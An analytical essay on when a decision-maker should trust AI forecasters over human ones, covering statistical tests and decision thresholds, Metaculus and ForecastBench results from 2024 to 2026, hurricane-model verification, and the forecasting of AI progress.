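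Eₜ = exp(λSₜ − ψ(λ)Vₜ)

Here Sₜ is the sum of the Ds so far, and Vₜ is the sum of the squared differences between each D and the average of the earlier ones. The number λ, between 0 and ½, sets the size of the bets, and ψ(λ) = [−ln(1 − 2λ) − 2λ]/4. The second term reduces the total when the results are erratic, so the director cannot win a large sum from a few lucky results. The same mathematics gives a *confidence sequence*, a running range that has a 95% chance of containing the average gap throughout the contest. An ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at a single point chosen in advance.

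Choe and Ramdas tried the method on 25,165 baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds. The odds had a better Brier score, by between 0.0006 and 0.0027. The evidence for this difference was very strong, with a betting total of nearly 3,000, but the difference itself was tiny. A director could be certain that one source was better and still have little reason to pay more for it.

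The basic form of the method requires each outcome to be known before the next one is forecast, though the questions need not be similar or independent. Many contests instead open dozens of questions at once and resolve them months later. Choe and Ramdas give versions for delayed results, but these are more cautious and so need more evidence.

### When the gap moves

A confidence sequence tracks the average gap between two forecasters since the first question, so it is a poor guide to the present if one of them has changed. In one of Choe and Ramdas's simulations, the forecaster who had led since question 2,000 became the worse one after question 6,000, and the evidence in that forecaster's favor grew large and then disappeared. When they compared methods for forecasting rain in Brussels, one method had a clear lead by 2012, lost it for about three years, and regained it in 2016.

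AI systems change faster than methods of forecasting rain. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its professional forecasters by mid-2027. By that spring, the professionals' lead over the best bots was already too small to confirm. The forecaster Robert de Neufville had written in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, calls that "probably true at the time" and says the machines are now close. (He has been working with Preseen, one of the AI forecasting companies.)

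The director can allow for change by treating the gap as something that drifts. Suppose the agency runs one contest per season. Let v be the variance of the director's current estimate of the gap (the square of its standard error), and u the variance of a single season's result. Each season, the director updates as follows:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (season's result − old estimate)

If skill is fixed, K = v/(v + u). If the gap drifts between seasons with variance d, K = (v + d)/(v + d + u). In both cases the new v is K × u.

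If skill is fixed, K shrinks as results accumulate, so every season gets equal weight in the end and a new one barely moves the estimate. If skill drifts, the director becomes less certain between seasons, so K never shrinks to zero and old results gradually lose influence.

Suppose the machine loses to the human by 0.020 in Brier score in each of three seasons, then wins the fourth by 0.010. Each result has a standard error of 0.005, which requires about 170 questions per season. A director who assumes that skill is fixed averages the four seasons and concludes that the human is better by 0.0125, with odds of more than a million to one that the human is better at all. Another director, who thinks the gap typically moves by about 0.01 between seasons, gives the latest season 83% of the weight and the first two about 3% between them. This director concludes that the machine is probably better,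 with an estimated lead of about 0.005 and odds of 6 to 1 that it is ahead.

The two directors have the same data and disagree completely, so the size of the drift deserves as much debate as the results. A director who sets the drift too high will react to noise and switch after every lucky season. Past movement in the scores can help in estimating the drift. So can the release of a new model, since the new version is in effect a different forecaster and its predecessor's scores indicate its skill only roughly.

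Human track records also go out of date. The superforecasters' scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison come from a single round of forecasts in July 2024, and the institute warns that the comparison grows less reliable over time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that even a new round would go out of date in the same way. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but it is right that we learn less from comparing a machine's latest score with a two-year-old human score than from comparing two scores from the same season.

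The director's prior should also weaken with age. Suppose the 90% confidence in the human came from a contest held a year ago, and there is a 30% chance that the ranking has reversed since. The probability that the human is better now is 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 66%, which is odds of about 2 to 1. The machine now needs a net lead of four instead of 11 to overcome those odds.

In chess, the case for overriding the machine has already weakened. In "freestyle" tournaments, where players could consult any program, teams of people and computers once beat computers playing alone. Behavioral Scientist's *Don't Touch the Computer* recounts that two American amateurs won the first such tournament in 2005, and that the best players overruled their machines only a handful of times a game. Grandmasters sometimes did badly because they interfered too often. The article described the best teams' advantage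 as "closing, if not closed" and concluded that nearly everyone else would do best to let the computer play alone.

In correspondence chess, players have days to think about each move and may consult programs. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, written by a player who won a 1996 tournament when the available programs were too weak to have much influence, recalls the game as exciting and competitive. Recent world championships have consisted almost entirely of draws, which suggests that human corrections no longer gain anything. The Spectator's *Man and machine* (2025) reports that a program that started each game without one of its knights beat the world's second-ranked player 14–2 at fast chess that year. Someone who concluded in 2005 that a person should supervise the computer had good evidence, and that evidence is still just as impressive, but the conclusion is now out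 of date.

### How costs set the burden of proof

The director now has odds that the machine is better, but the odds don't say when to switch. That depends on what the two possible mistakes cost. Let A be the cost of switching to the machine when the human is better, and B the cost of keeping the human when the machine is better. If p is the probability that the machine is better, switching has an expected cost of (1 − p) × A and staying has an expected cost of p × B. The director should switch when staying costs more, which means when

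p/(1 − p) > A/B

The burden of proof for switching to the machine depends on how many times worse it is to switch wrongly than to stay wrongly. A decision-maker should switch once the posterior odds in the machine's favor exceed that number. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the odds only need to pass even. If wrongly switching is nine times as bad, they must pass 9 to 1, a probability of 90%, which is about where lawyers put proof beyond reasonable doubt.

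Suppose the better forecaster would save the agency $100,000 over the next year, and installing the machine costs $20,000. Wrongly switching then costs $120,000, while wrongly staying costs $80,000, because the agency forgoes the savings but keeps the installation money. The first cost is 1.5 times the second, so the director should switch when the machine has a 60% chance of being better. With the original prior, reaching that probability takes a lead of 13, compared with 11 if installation were free.

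Odds of 9 to 1 would require a lead of 22. Installation would have to cost $80,000, or 80% of what the better forecaster is worth, to justify that requirement on its own. A longer horizon weakens the case for waiting. If the savings continued for five years, the $20,000 installation cost would matter so little that a lead of 12 would be enough.

### Counting the same prior twice

People often demand more proof from a machine than from a person, on the grounds that people have always been better at this kind of work. If the director starts at 9 to 1 for the human for that reason, the posterior odds already include the human track record. If the director then requires posterior odds of 9 to 1 for the machine before switching, for the same reason, the director has counted that record twice.

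When the two mistakes are equally bad, a lead of 11 is enough to justify switching. A director who waits for 22 is acting as if the prior were 81 to 1, which is nearly 99% confidence that the human is better. The director may be that confident, but claiming 90% and adding "strong evidence required" sounds merely careful and avoids having to defend the 99%.

A director can check for this by asking whether the extra demand would remain if the prior had been even. Installing the machine would still cost $20,000, so a demand based on that expense would remain, but one based on the human's past success would not, because an even prior assumes no such success.

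The best defense of demanding extra evidence is a reason other than the prior, such as switching costs. But the agency's figures suggest that ordinary switching costs justify demanding only slightly more evidence.

A switch that is hard to reverse can justify requiring much more evidence. Suppose the agency would dismiss its forecasters after switching and need five years to rebuild the team. A wrong switch would then cost five years of savings, while a wrong decision to stay would cost one, because the director could correct it at the next annual review. The ratio is 5, and the machine needs a lead of 19. Recht's worry that deference to formulas erodes expertise would support a ratio like this. But the agency can lower the ratio by keeping a few people forecasting alongside the machine for a year or two, which would make a bad switch much cheaper to reverse and remove most of the reason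 for the higher bar.

Sellers also have an incentive to exaggerate. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of its system, each exactly as good as the human, on separate sets of 220 questions. There is about an 80% chance that at least one version will finish with a lead of 22 or more. If the company publishes only that result, it will look like strong evidence to the director but provide almost none. A similar problem can arise without dishonesty. Dominus tested 527 entries on a public forecasting benchmark against market prices and found two that appeared to beat the market, about as many as chance would produce.

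Sellers' tendency to exaggerate is a good reason for suspicion, but it affects the strength of the evidence, not the costs of a mistake. The right response is to let each reported win move the odds by a factor of less than 0.55/0.45, or to ignore the seller's results and run a new test. A director who discounts the wins and also raises the threshold for reversing the default has counted the exaggeration twice. The same suspicion should apply to anyone with something to sell, including companies that sell human forecasts. If an independent contest publishes every entrant's scores and the director picked the machine before it began, the machine's wins should count in full because there is no selective reporting to correct for.

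## The record of AI and human forecasters from 2024 to 2026

Metaculus has compared professional human forecasters with AI systems, which it calls bots, in six seasons since mid-2024. The contests are now part of a program with three parts, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval* (2026): a leaderboard of AI models that all run on the same prompt, tournaments for bots that outside developers build, and human forecasts to measure both against.

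### Ten professionals against ten bots

The contest from the second quarter of 2025 is typical. Metaculus gave the bots 348 questions on subjects such as politics, economics and technology. It also picked ten professionals for their past accuracy and clear explanations. They forecast 96 of the same questions, 93 of which allowed a direct comparison. The professionals could read and discuss one another's forecasts, but the bots could not see them. Metaculus then made a team of the ten bots with the best scores on the other 255 questions, so no bot could join through good luck on the 93 used for the comparison. On yes-or-no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

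The bots' score against the professionals on a yes-or-no question is

100 × ln(b/h)

where b is the probability the bot team gave to the answer that turned out to be right, and h is the probability the human team gave it. Zero means the two did equally well, and a negative score means the humans did better. Suppose an event happens after the humans gave it 70% and the bots gave it 57%. The bots score about −20.5, close to their average for that season. Their average in summer 2026 was −0.26, which is like giving 69.8% when the humans gave 70%.

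| Season | Bots' average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The professionals finished ahead every time, but only three of their wins were statistically significant, all before 2026. The last interval in the table is derived from the p-value of 0.935 that Wilson reports for the summer.

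Unlike the Brier score, this score has no upper limit on the penalty for a confident mistake. If the bots gave 1% to something that happened and the humans gave it 10%, the bots would score −230 on that question. Over 99 questions, that would lower their average by 2.3 points, more than the gap in either 2026 season. Metaculus found that the professionals were closer on 64% of the questions in spring 2026, but the bots won many of theirs by larger margins, so the averages were nearly level.

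Metaculus also ranked the professionals and bots individually. All ten professionals finished above every bot in the second quarter of 2025, nine did in spring 2026, and four did in summer. In spring, the human and bot teams almost tied even though nine professionals beat every bot. This is probably because the professionals had learned from one another before giving their forecasts, while the bots worked separately and benefited only when Metaculus combined their forecasts. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the human team that spring, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding weak bots lowered the score, and in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

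A single bot is therefore likely to be somewhat less accurate than the team results suggest. A single professional may be too, since these professionals did not work alone.

### How far the gap has moved

If the gap between people and bots never changed, the 2025 results should still count, and the best estimate would weight each result by its precision. The standard error is about 4.3 points for the Q2 2025 average and about 3.2 for the summer 2026 average. Weighting the results this way would put the humans about 7 points ahead.

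If the gap's drift from one contest to the next has a standard deviation of 20 points, the drift formula from the agency example gives the summer result about 98% of the weight, and the humans' estimated lead falls to 0.7 points.

Choosing a drift of 20 points after seeing the scores move by about that much is partly circular, but smaller values lead to a similar conclusion. A drift of 10 points gives a human lead of about 1.8 points, and a drift of 5 gives about 4. Assuming no drift is hard to defend, because the change from −20.03 in Q2 2025 to −1.25 in spring 2026 is about four times its standard error. In the two 2026 seasons alone, the humans led by about 1 point, give or take 3.

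Some of this movement comes from a change in question types, not in the skill of AI systems. The 2024 contests had only yes-or-no questions. Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and the bots handled them badly at first. On yes-or-no questions alone, the bots scored −14.8 in Q2 2025 and −2.51 in spring 2026. The spring 2026 score is still clearly better than the 2024 scores of −11.3 and −8.9, but the improvement is smaller than in the full table.

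The members of both teams also changed, and the humans probably got better. The professionals told Metaculus that learning to work together had helped them more than AI tools had. A bot running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, fell from fourth among the bots in the first contest to 82nd of 96 in the fourth. So the bots as a group were probably improving too, even as the professionals pulled further ahead.

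None of this explains away the near tie in 2026. In mid-2025 there was good reason to make the professionals the default on short-term public questions like these. That reason has mostly gone, but the bots' accuracy doesn't justify making them the default either.

### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is a seasonal contest that people and bots enter on the same terms. In spring 2026, humans took the top two places and a bot from Preseen came third. In July, Astral Codex Ten reported that Metaculus users gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer contest. A bot won on September 5, and other AI systems came second and fifth.

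Jeffrey Liang, a self-described polymath in Texas, built the winning bot. He estimates that he spent under 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the bot beat four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

The Cup is weaker evidence than the contests with the professionals. Hundreds of people enter, but they are not necessarily the world's best forecasters. Points go to whoever stays closest to the right answer for longest, which probably favors a program that can check the news at any hour. Luck also matters a great deal. Only two of the top ten humans in the spring Cup were in the top ten partway through the summer Cup. De Neufville, who works with Preseen, compares Preseen's good placing to an exhibition result. The next Cup runs until January 1, 2027 (Metaculus,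 2026).

These winning systems also differ from an ordinary chatbot, so their record is a poor guide to whether to trust a chatbot's forecast. Metaculus has entered plain bots, which give a leading model a simple prompt and a news search. In the spring 2026 Cup, its plain bot came 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast most of the questions. Metaculus' *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) estimates that a good developer's additions improve forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. By November, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put the lag between plain and specialized systems at about six months.

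### ForecastBench

Well before 2026, some researchers claimed that AI had caught up with human forecasters, but they mostly tested it on events that had already happened. One team reported a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.0934 for its system, against 0.0952 for a human crowd, on 177 past Metaculus questions. The system's score was 0.0999 before a statistical correction that the crowd's forecasts did not get. Its searches may also have turned up articles written after the outcome was known. An informal check found that the result did not hold on other questions.

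The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench avoids this problem by asking about events that have not happened yet. Half of the 500 questions in each round are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from sources such as stock prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. The other half are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites and are more likely to concern one-off events.

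In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters. AI systems had already matched them on dataset questions in May, and a system from Cassi AI had now become the first identified system to rank above the median superforecaster on market questions. None of the leading systems from Cassi, xAI and Google DeepMind differed significantly from the superforecasters, with p-values between 0.14 and 0.41.

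In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, Hatch quotes the institute's confirmation that newer AI systems have faced none of the questions from the superforecasters' 2024 round. The institute therefore has to adjust scores for the difficulty of the questions. On market questions, it takes the forecaster's Brier score and subtracts the score that the market price on the day forecasts were due would have earned. By this measure, Cassi's system scored −0.0220 and the superforecasters −0.0173, where lower is better. Each figure has a standard error of about 0.009, so the gap of 0.0047 could easily be chance.

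The institute reasonably cautions that the results are more consistent with parity than with AI being ahead, and that they may shift as more questions resolve. They have shifted before. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. A month later, three of them had dropped below, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026) attributed the brief lead to noise in a small sample. By July, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard.

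The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. It had published no results by early December.

### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, the company that certifies superforecasters, has disputed the July announcement in detail. Apart from the age of the human forecasts, its first complaint is that the participants worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, which is not how superforecasters normally work. Good Judgment cites experiments in which teams consistently did better than individuals.

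This is a serious flaw in ForecastBench, but the Metaculus contests don't have it. In those contests, people and bots answered the same questions in the same season, and the people worked as a team. The results also suggest near parity. Hatch, writing for Good Judgment, objects that Metaculus's professionals are not certified Superforecasters, a title for which the company considers only people who have made at least 100 forecasts on its own site. A certified team might have beaten the bots by more, but nobody has tested this.

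In July, Good Judgment also cited Metaculus's statement that its professionals had led the bots "by a large margin." That statement was accurate for the four contests Metaculus had published by then. In September, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) updated the record.

Good Judgment's second complaint is about the benchmark's questions. The institute's examples of market questions were whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Good Judgment replies that anyone could answer these from a sports database or climate records, and that its clients ask messier questions, such as those about a new geopolitical crisis with little data behind it. If so, forecasters' results on the benchmark may not carry over to those clients' questions, whoever is ahead.

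The third complaint is that AI systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. A system that repeats the price may be accurate, but someone who can already see the price learns nothing from it. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and some of them wrote about using them, so relying on the price isn't unique to machines.

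Good Judgment's best evidence on this point is a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market but, according to its own output, relied heavily on market-based figures. Good Judgment says its superforecasters did better than the market. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's figure was in the low 90s and the AI's had dipped below 90%. But the Fed normally decides on rates eight times a year, so the test covers little more than a dozen decisions. Forecasting 100% instead of 92% for a cut that happens also improves the Brier score on that question by only 0.0064.

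### Has anyone beaten the market price?

In August 2026, Dominus found that 442 of the 527 ForecastBench entries tested did significantly worse than the market price, after correcting for the number of tests. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters seemed to beat the market, and neither lead was significant after the same correction.

The article describes the 442 as scoring worse than the price they were shown, but the test used a later price. Forecasters see a price from ten days before their forecasts are due, and the test compared them with the price on the due date. The later price reflects ten more days of news and is more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 against 0.0843. The comparison may still be fair for systems that can search the web, because they could have looked up the later price. But the earlier price is the right one for judging whether a forecaster added anything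 to what ForecastBench supplied. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 did no better than the earlier price.

The institute's own test models forecast much better when they are given the price. The institute runs them on the same questions with and without it, and reports results on an index where 100 is perfect and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Repeating the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' adjustments to it made their forecasts worse on the whole.

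These test models cannot search the news, so their results are weak evidence of what Cassi's system could do alone. But they are a good reason to check what information a forecasting system had when it made the forecasts in its record. If a market already exists for a question, a person should compare the machine's forecast with the market price before comparing it with their own opinion. If there is no market, the machine's record on market questions may overstate how accurate it will be.

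Good Judgment has since published its own comparison of its superforecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 races, with no AI system taking part. *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.086 for the superforecasters and 0.101 for Polymarket if the Democrat won the undecided race in Alaska, and 0.108 and 0.130 if the Republican won. The superforecasters had been more confident than the market about the Democrats who won in Iowa, Ohio and Michigan, but one correct view of the national mood could explain all three forecasts.

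Most of the people arguing about these results have a commercial interest in them. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, owns the trademark on "Superforecaster" and is building its own AI forecasting tools. FutureSearch, Preseen and Mantic sell AI forecasts. A founder of Preseen told The Straits Times (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*) that hedge funds are among the quickest to buy them. Metaculus runs the contests and hires out its professional forecasters.

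The startups often cite trading profits. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, but developers who lost money have no reason to mention it. Profit is also a poor measure of accuracy per question. As Alexander points out, an AI can search hundreds of markets a week for mispriced bets, so it could earn far more than a person who forecasts each question equally well.

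### Is there a ceiling?

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially if the humans worked in teams with simple tools. They think AI and the best human forecasters are probably already close to the limit of what anyone can predict, because much of the error in such forecasts is irreducible. Unlike chess, where a better player can always find a better move, an election may depend on accidents that nobody can foresee.

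Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, but results near parity are weak evidence for it, because a machine on its way past the best humans would also be level with them for a while. Alexander wrote in July 2026 that he generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor but had found no decisive refutation of this claim. He expected the answer to start becoming clear within a year.

In August he took up a similar argument from Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote a 2010 study of forecasts about American football and film revenues. In that study, prediction markets reduced the typical error of simple statistical models by only 3% for football and 6% for films. If clever people trading in a market can barely improve on a simple model, perhaps little more can be predicted.

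Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* replies that sports leagues try to make games unpredictable by using salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. World events are not designed this way. On Metaculus's questions, the professionals beat a constant forecast of 50% by 0.13 in Brier score, compared with about 0.04 for the markets in the football study. Reeves and his coauthors had anticipated part of this reply by checking games between strong and weak teams separately, and the markets' advantage was still small.

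Alexander's comparison shows that world events are more predictable than football. But it measures how much people have predicted so far, so it doesn't show how much more they could predict.

To estimate how much AI forecasting could still improve, Alexander supposes that AI's eventual advantage over people will match one of three earlier advances: prediction markets over simple models, the elite forecasting team Samotsvety over ordinary superforecasters, or chess programs over grandmasters. If a market of skilled people gives a 50% chance to an event that is going to happen, the best possible AI would, on his figures, give it 54%, 56% or 62% on average. He puts the chance that AI will go far beyond the best humans at about 70%. These numbers are best treated as illustrations, because they rest on analogies and what he calls napkin math.

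Even a move from 50% to 54% implies larger disagreements on individual questions. Suppose the AI is calibrated and its forecasts vary around 50% with variance V. Its average forecast for the events that happen is then 0.5 + 2V, because it gives higher probabilities to events that are more likely to occur. An average of 54% means V is 0.02, so the AI would typically differ from the market by about 14 percentage points. Its Brier score would also be lower, and therefore better, than the market's by V. With an average of 62%, the typical difference would be about 24 points and the Brier score would be 0.06 lower.

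How much would it cost to follow the worse source? Imagine a manager who can pay for protection against a possible loss of $100,000, where the price of protection is equally likely to be anything up to $100,000. The manager buys if the price is below the forecast probability times $100,000. If the forecast is wrong by e, it leads to a bad decision only when the price falls in the gap between the forecast and the true probability. This happens with probability e, and the average cost when it does is half of e × $100,000. The expected cost is therefore

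½ × e² × $100,000

Averaged over many decisions, the cost of using the worse source is half the difference in Brier scores times the amount at stake.

| Difference in Brier score | Average cost per $100,000 decision |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | $100 |
| 0.02 | $1,000 |
| 0.06 | $3,000 |

If the ceiling is low, the best people and the best machines will stay near the top row, and choosing the less accurate one will rarely matter much. The choice should then depend on price and speed. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, according to the Hindustan Times, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars for one that takes ten minutes. With an advantage of 0.002, the human forecast would be worth an extra $10,000 only if at least $10 million was at stake. If the ceiling is high and AI approaches it, the machine will be both cheaper and much more accurate, and relying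 on human forecasters out of habit will become expensive.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do much better than trained forecasters. Even if they are right, an untrained person who overrides a machine could still make the forecast less accurate. The median member of the public ranked second on ForecastBench in 2024, behind only the superforecasters, but had fallen to 22nd by October 2025. On Alexander's rough scale, the average person scores 0, the best AI forecasters about 30 and the professionals about 35. The gap between these systems and someone with no forecasting record who overrides them on a hunch is much larger than any gap the contests are trying to measure.

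## How far a record carries to a different question

Most questions in the contests between people and AI systems were about public events a few weeks or months away. Someone who wants to know what a new law would do, or what the world will look like in 2050, has to judge whether the results apply to those questions. This is a form of the *reference class problem*, because they have to choose which of a forecaster's past forecasts to count. A five-day prediction of a hurricane's path toward Florida is a hurricane forecast, an Atlantic forecast and a five-day forecast, and the same forecaster may have a different record on each.

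No formula determines which past forecasts to use when judging a new one. Including only those that closely resemble it may leave just a handful, while including more may bring in many that are irrelevant.

### One hurricane model, several records

The US National Hurricane Center forecasts each active storm's position and maximum wind up to five days ahead, and issues a new forecast every six hours. In 2025 its forecasters began consulting AI models, including one from Google DeepMind. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports that by September 6, 2026, the DeepMind model's five-day path forecasts were as much as 30% better than the center's, but its forecasts of storm strength were only about as good as the center's.

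The center's own *Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) gives more detailed figures for 2025, with average errors by ocean and lead time. The table compares the DeepMind model's error with the official forecast's, so −15% means the model's error was 15% smaller.

| | 1 day | 2 days | 3 days | 4 days | 5 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantic, path | −15% | −16% | −18% | −2% | +3% |
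| Eastern Pacific, path | +1% | −6% | −14% | −27% | −22% |
| Atlantic, strength | +1% | −6% | 0% | +1% | +7% |
| Eastern Pacific, strength | +9% | +12% | +23% | +10% | +18% |

In the Atlantic, the model's advantage over the official forecast in predicting storm paths was largest at three days and had disappeared by five. In the eastern Pacific, the two were equally accurate on paths at one day, and the model was much more accurate at four and five days. But the official forecast predicted storm strength in the eastern Pacific better at every lead time.

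Suppose someone in Florida had wanted a five-day path forecast for an Atlantic hurricane in early October 2026. The 30% figure is recent, but it combines the Atlantic with the Pacific and includes no Atlantic hurricanes. According to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026), the Atlantic had only one all season, Isaias, which struck in October. The 2025 Atlantic record is a closer match, but it covers only 59 five-day forecasts from at most eleven named storms, and forecasts made six hours apart for the same storm share much of their error, so a 3% deficit could easily be chance. The best guess would have been that the model was ahead, but by less than 30%.

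When Isaias formed, traditional physics-based models predicted a track toward Louisiana or Mississippi, while DeepMind's predicted one toward the Florida Panhandle. Forecasters at the National Hurricane Center kept close to DeepMind's model from the start, according to KSL's *Why the National Hurricane Center bet big on AI to forecast Isaias*, and the storm came ashore near Destin, Florida. However, the official forecast of Isaias's strength was 20 to 40% more accurate than the model's, the center's director told reporters. Infobae's *El modelo de IA de Google acertó la ruta del huracán Isaias* (2026) reports that the model also did badly on the path of Hurricane Simon in the eastern Pacific, where its record on paths had been excellent. One storm is weak evidence either way, as the center's science officer told Freedman (2025), in *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*,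 after the model had done very well on Hurricane Melissa.

Forecasters produce the official forecast by blending several models using their own judgment, and in 2026 the center added DeepMind's to some of the formulas it uses to combine them, according to The Straits Times' *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*. Comparing the official forecast with DeepMind's therefore measures whether the other models and the forecasters' judgment improve on DeepMind's output. For storm paths, they have mostly made it less accurate, partly because the center deliberately changes its forecasts gradually. Officials planning an evacuation can't work with a prediction that jumps every six hours. For Hurricane Lowell, DeepMind's model had the smaller average error, but a former branch chief at the center thought the official forecast had settled on the right path sooner.

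The European weather center's AI model also beat the official path forecasts in 2025, but Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) calls it "a total flop" at forecasting strength. The director of the US center explains that earlier AI models learned from general weather data, while the center helped Google train its model on detailed records of past hurricanes. A user who knew this could have predicted the failure on strength before seeing any forecasts.

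Success at forecasting individual storms is no guide to the different task of forecasting how busy a whole season will be. According to WLRN's *Powerful El Niño brings Atlantic hurricane activity to historic lows in 2026* (2026), Colorado State University predicted in April 2026 that Atlantic activity would be 73% of average and had lowered its forecast to 41% by July. Actual activity was 16% of average.

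### Combining a narrow record with a broad one

Users don't have to choose a single reference class. They can combine a forecaster's record on one kind of question with its record overall:

estimated lead = w × (lead on this kind) + (1 − w) × (lead overall)

w = k²/(k² + s²/n)

Here n is the number of scored questions of this kind, s is the spread of score differences across questions, and k is how much the lead typically varies across kinds of question.

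Suppose a machine beats a person by 0.010 in Brier score over several thousand questions, but trails by 0.020 on the 20 that most resemble the new one. Let s be 0.13, the larger value from the earlier sample-size table. If leads vary little between kinds of question, with k at 0.01, the 20 questions get 11% of the weight, and the machine's estimated lead on the new question is about 0.007. If k is 0.03, they get 52%, and the person is ahead by an estimated 0.005. The hurricane figures suggest k can be large, since the same model went from 22% better to 18% worse between two questions about the same storms.

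With no scored questions of the new kind, w is zero, so the best estimate is still the machine's overall lead of 0.010, but that estimate is less certain. The machine has an 84% chance of being ahead if k is 0.01 and a 63% chance if k is 0.03. An unfamiliar question moves the odds closer to even, but it is no reason to think the person is better.

### Forecasts of AI progress

Skilled forecasters usually start from a base rate and adjust it slightly for whatever is unusual about the present. On AI progress, this method has repeatedly produced forecasts that were too low. Astral Codex Ten recounts that in summer 2026, top human and AI forecasters saw a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize, that year. In November, AI helped prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis. Metaculus users had given a bot a 15% chance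 of winning the summer Cup, and a bot won. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in a survey published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028. Five months later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with them.

The 5% was easy to defend at the time. The prizes date from 2000, and mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the next 26 years, a rate of about 4% a year. AI experts gave similar odds. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Tetlock and Karger, 2025) reports that the median expert put the chance of AI solving one, or substantially helping to, by 2040 at 60%, which is about 6% a year if spread evenly over 15 years. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) has stricter criteria, requiring the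 AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Its 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035.

These misses may have come from counting past results when the growth rate was the better guide. Suppose the number of important results doubles every year. The average of the last five years is then only about a fifth of next year's number, and a forecaster who relies on it will be too low by the same proportion every year, however much data accumulates. People who reasoned from *scaling laws*, the regular improvement of AI systems as developers use more data and computing power, would have done better. The misses don't necessarily show that base rates are the wrong tool for AI, because a trend is also a kind of base rate. A forecaster could ask how often AI trends have continued for another year.

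The other reading is that forecasters had one piece of bad luck that affected many questions at once. Suppose 20 possible AI advances each have a 10% chance of happening. If they were independent, the chance of eight or more happening would be about 1 in 2,400. But suppose instead that there is a 15% chance of fast progress, and that each advance has a 50% chance if progress is fast and a 3% chance otherwise. Each advance still has about a 10% chance overall, but the chance of eight or more happening is now 13%. A forecaster who said 10% for each could therefore have been perfectly calibrated and still appear to have done badly.

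This defense works for a single year but is less convincing for several, because forecasters can update. After being too low in 2023, they should have raised their estimates for 2024, and kept adjusting until they could no longer predict the direction of their next miss. Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and he describes a run of misses over the four years between 2022 and 2026. If each year's error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of four low years in a row would be 1 in 16. If the method errs low 90% of the time, the chance is about 66%, or about ten times as high, so the run is evidence of a flaw in the method.

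That ratio is too generous, because people remember the surprising misses and choose which ones to list. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a fairer test, a survey that collected forecasts in advance. Two staff members at the AI Futures Project, a group known for expecting rapid progress, came 10th and 16th out of 413, though the group's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* names only those who agreed to share their forecasts. AI also improved faster than the combined forecast on Cybench, a test of hacking skills. But the same staff expected more progress than occurred on two other benchmarks, one for software repairs and one for AI research tasks. Raising every forecast about AI would have made some of them worse.

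The method probably does have a weakness, though a smaller one than the famous misses suggest. Forecasters can measure the bias and correct for it. Suppose AI advances that they gave a 10% chance have happened 20% of the time. Their odds were then too low by a factor of 2.25. The same correction raises the 5% forecast for a Millennium Problem to about 11%, so even a forecaster who knew about the bias would have bet against the proof.

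Asking an AI forecaster to adopt a different outlook doesn't seem to help. Researchers at the institute told Alexander that a forecaster prompted to assume rapid AI progress raises all its AI-related estimates without working out what the assumption implies.
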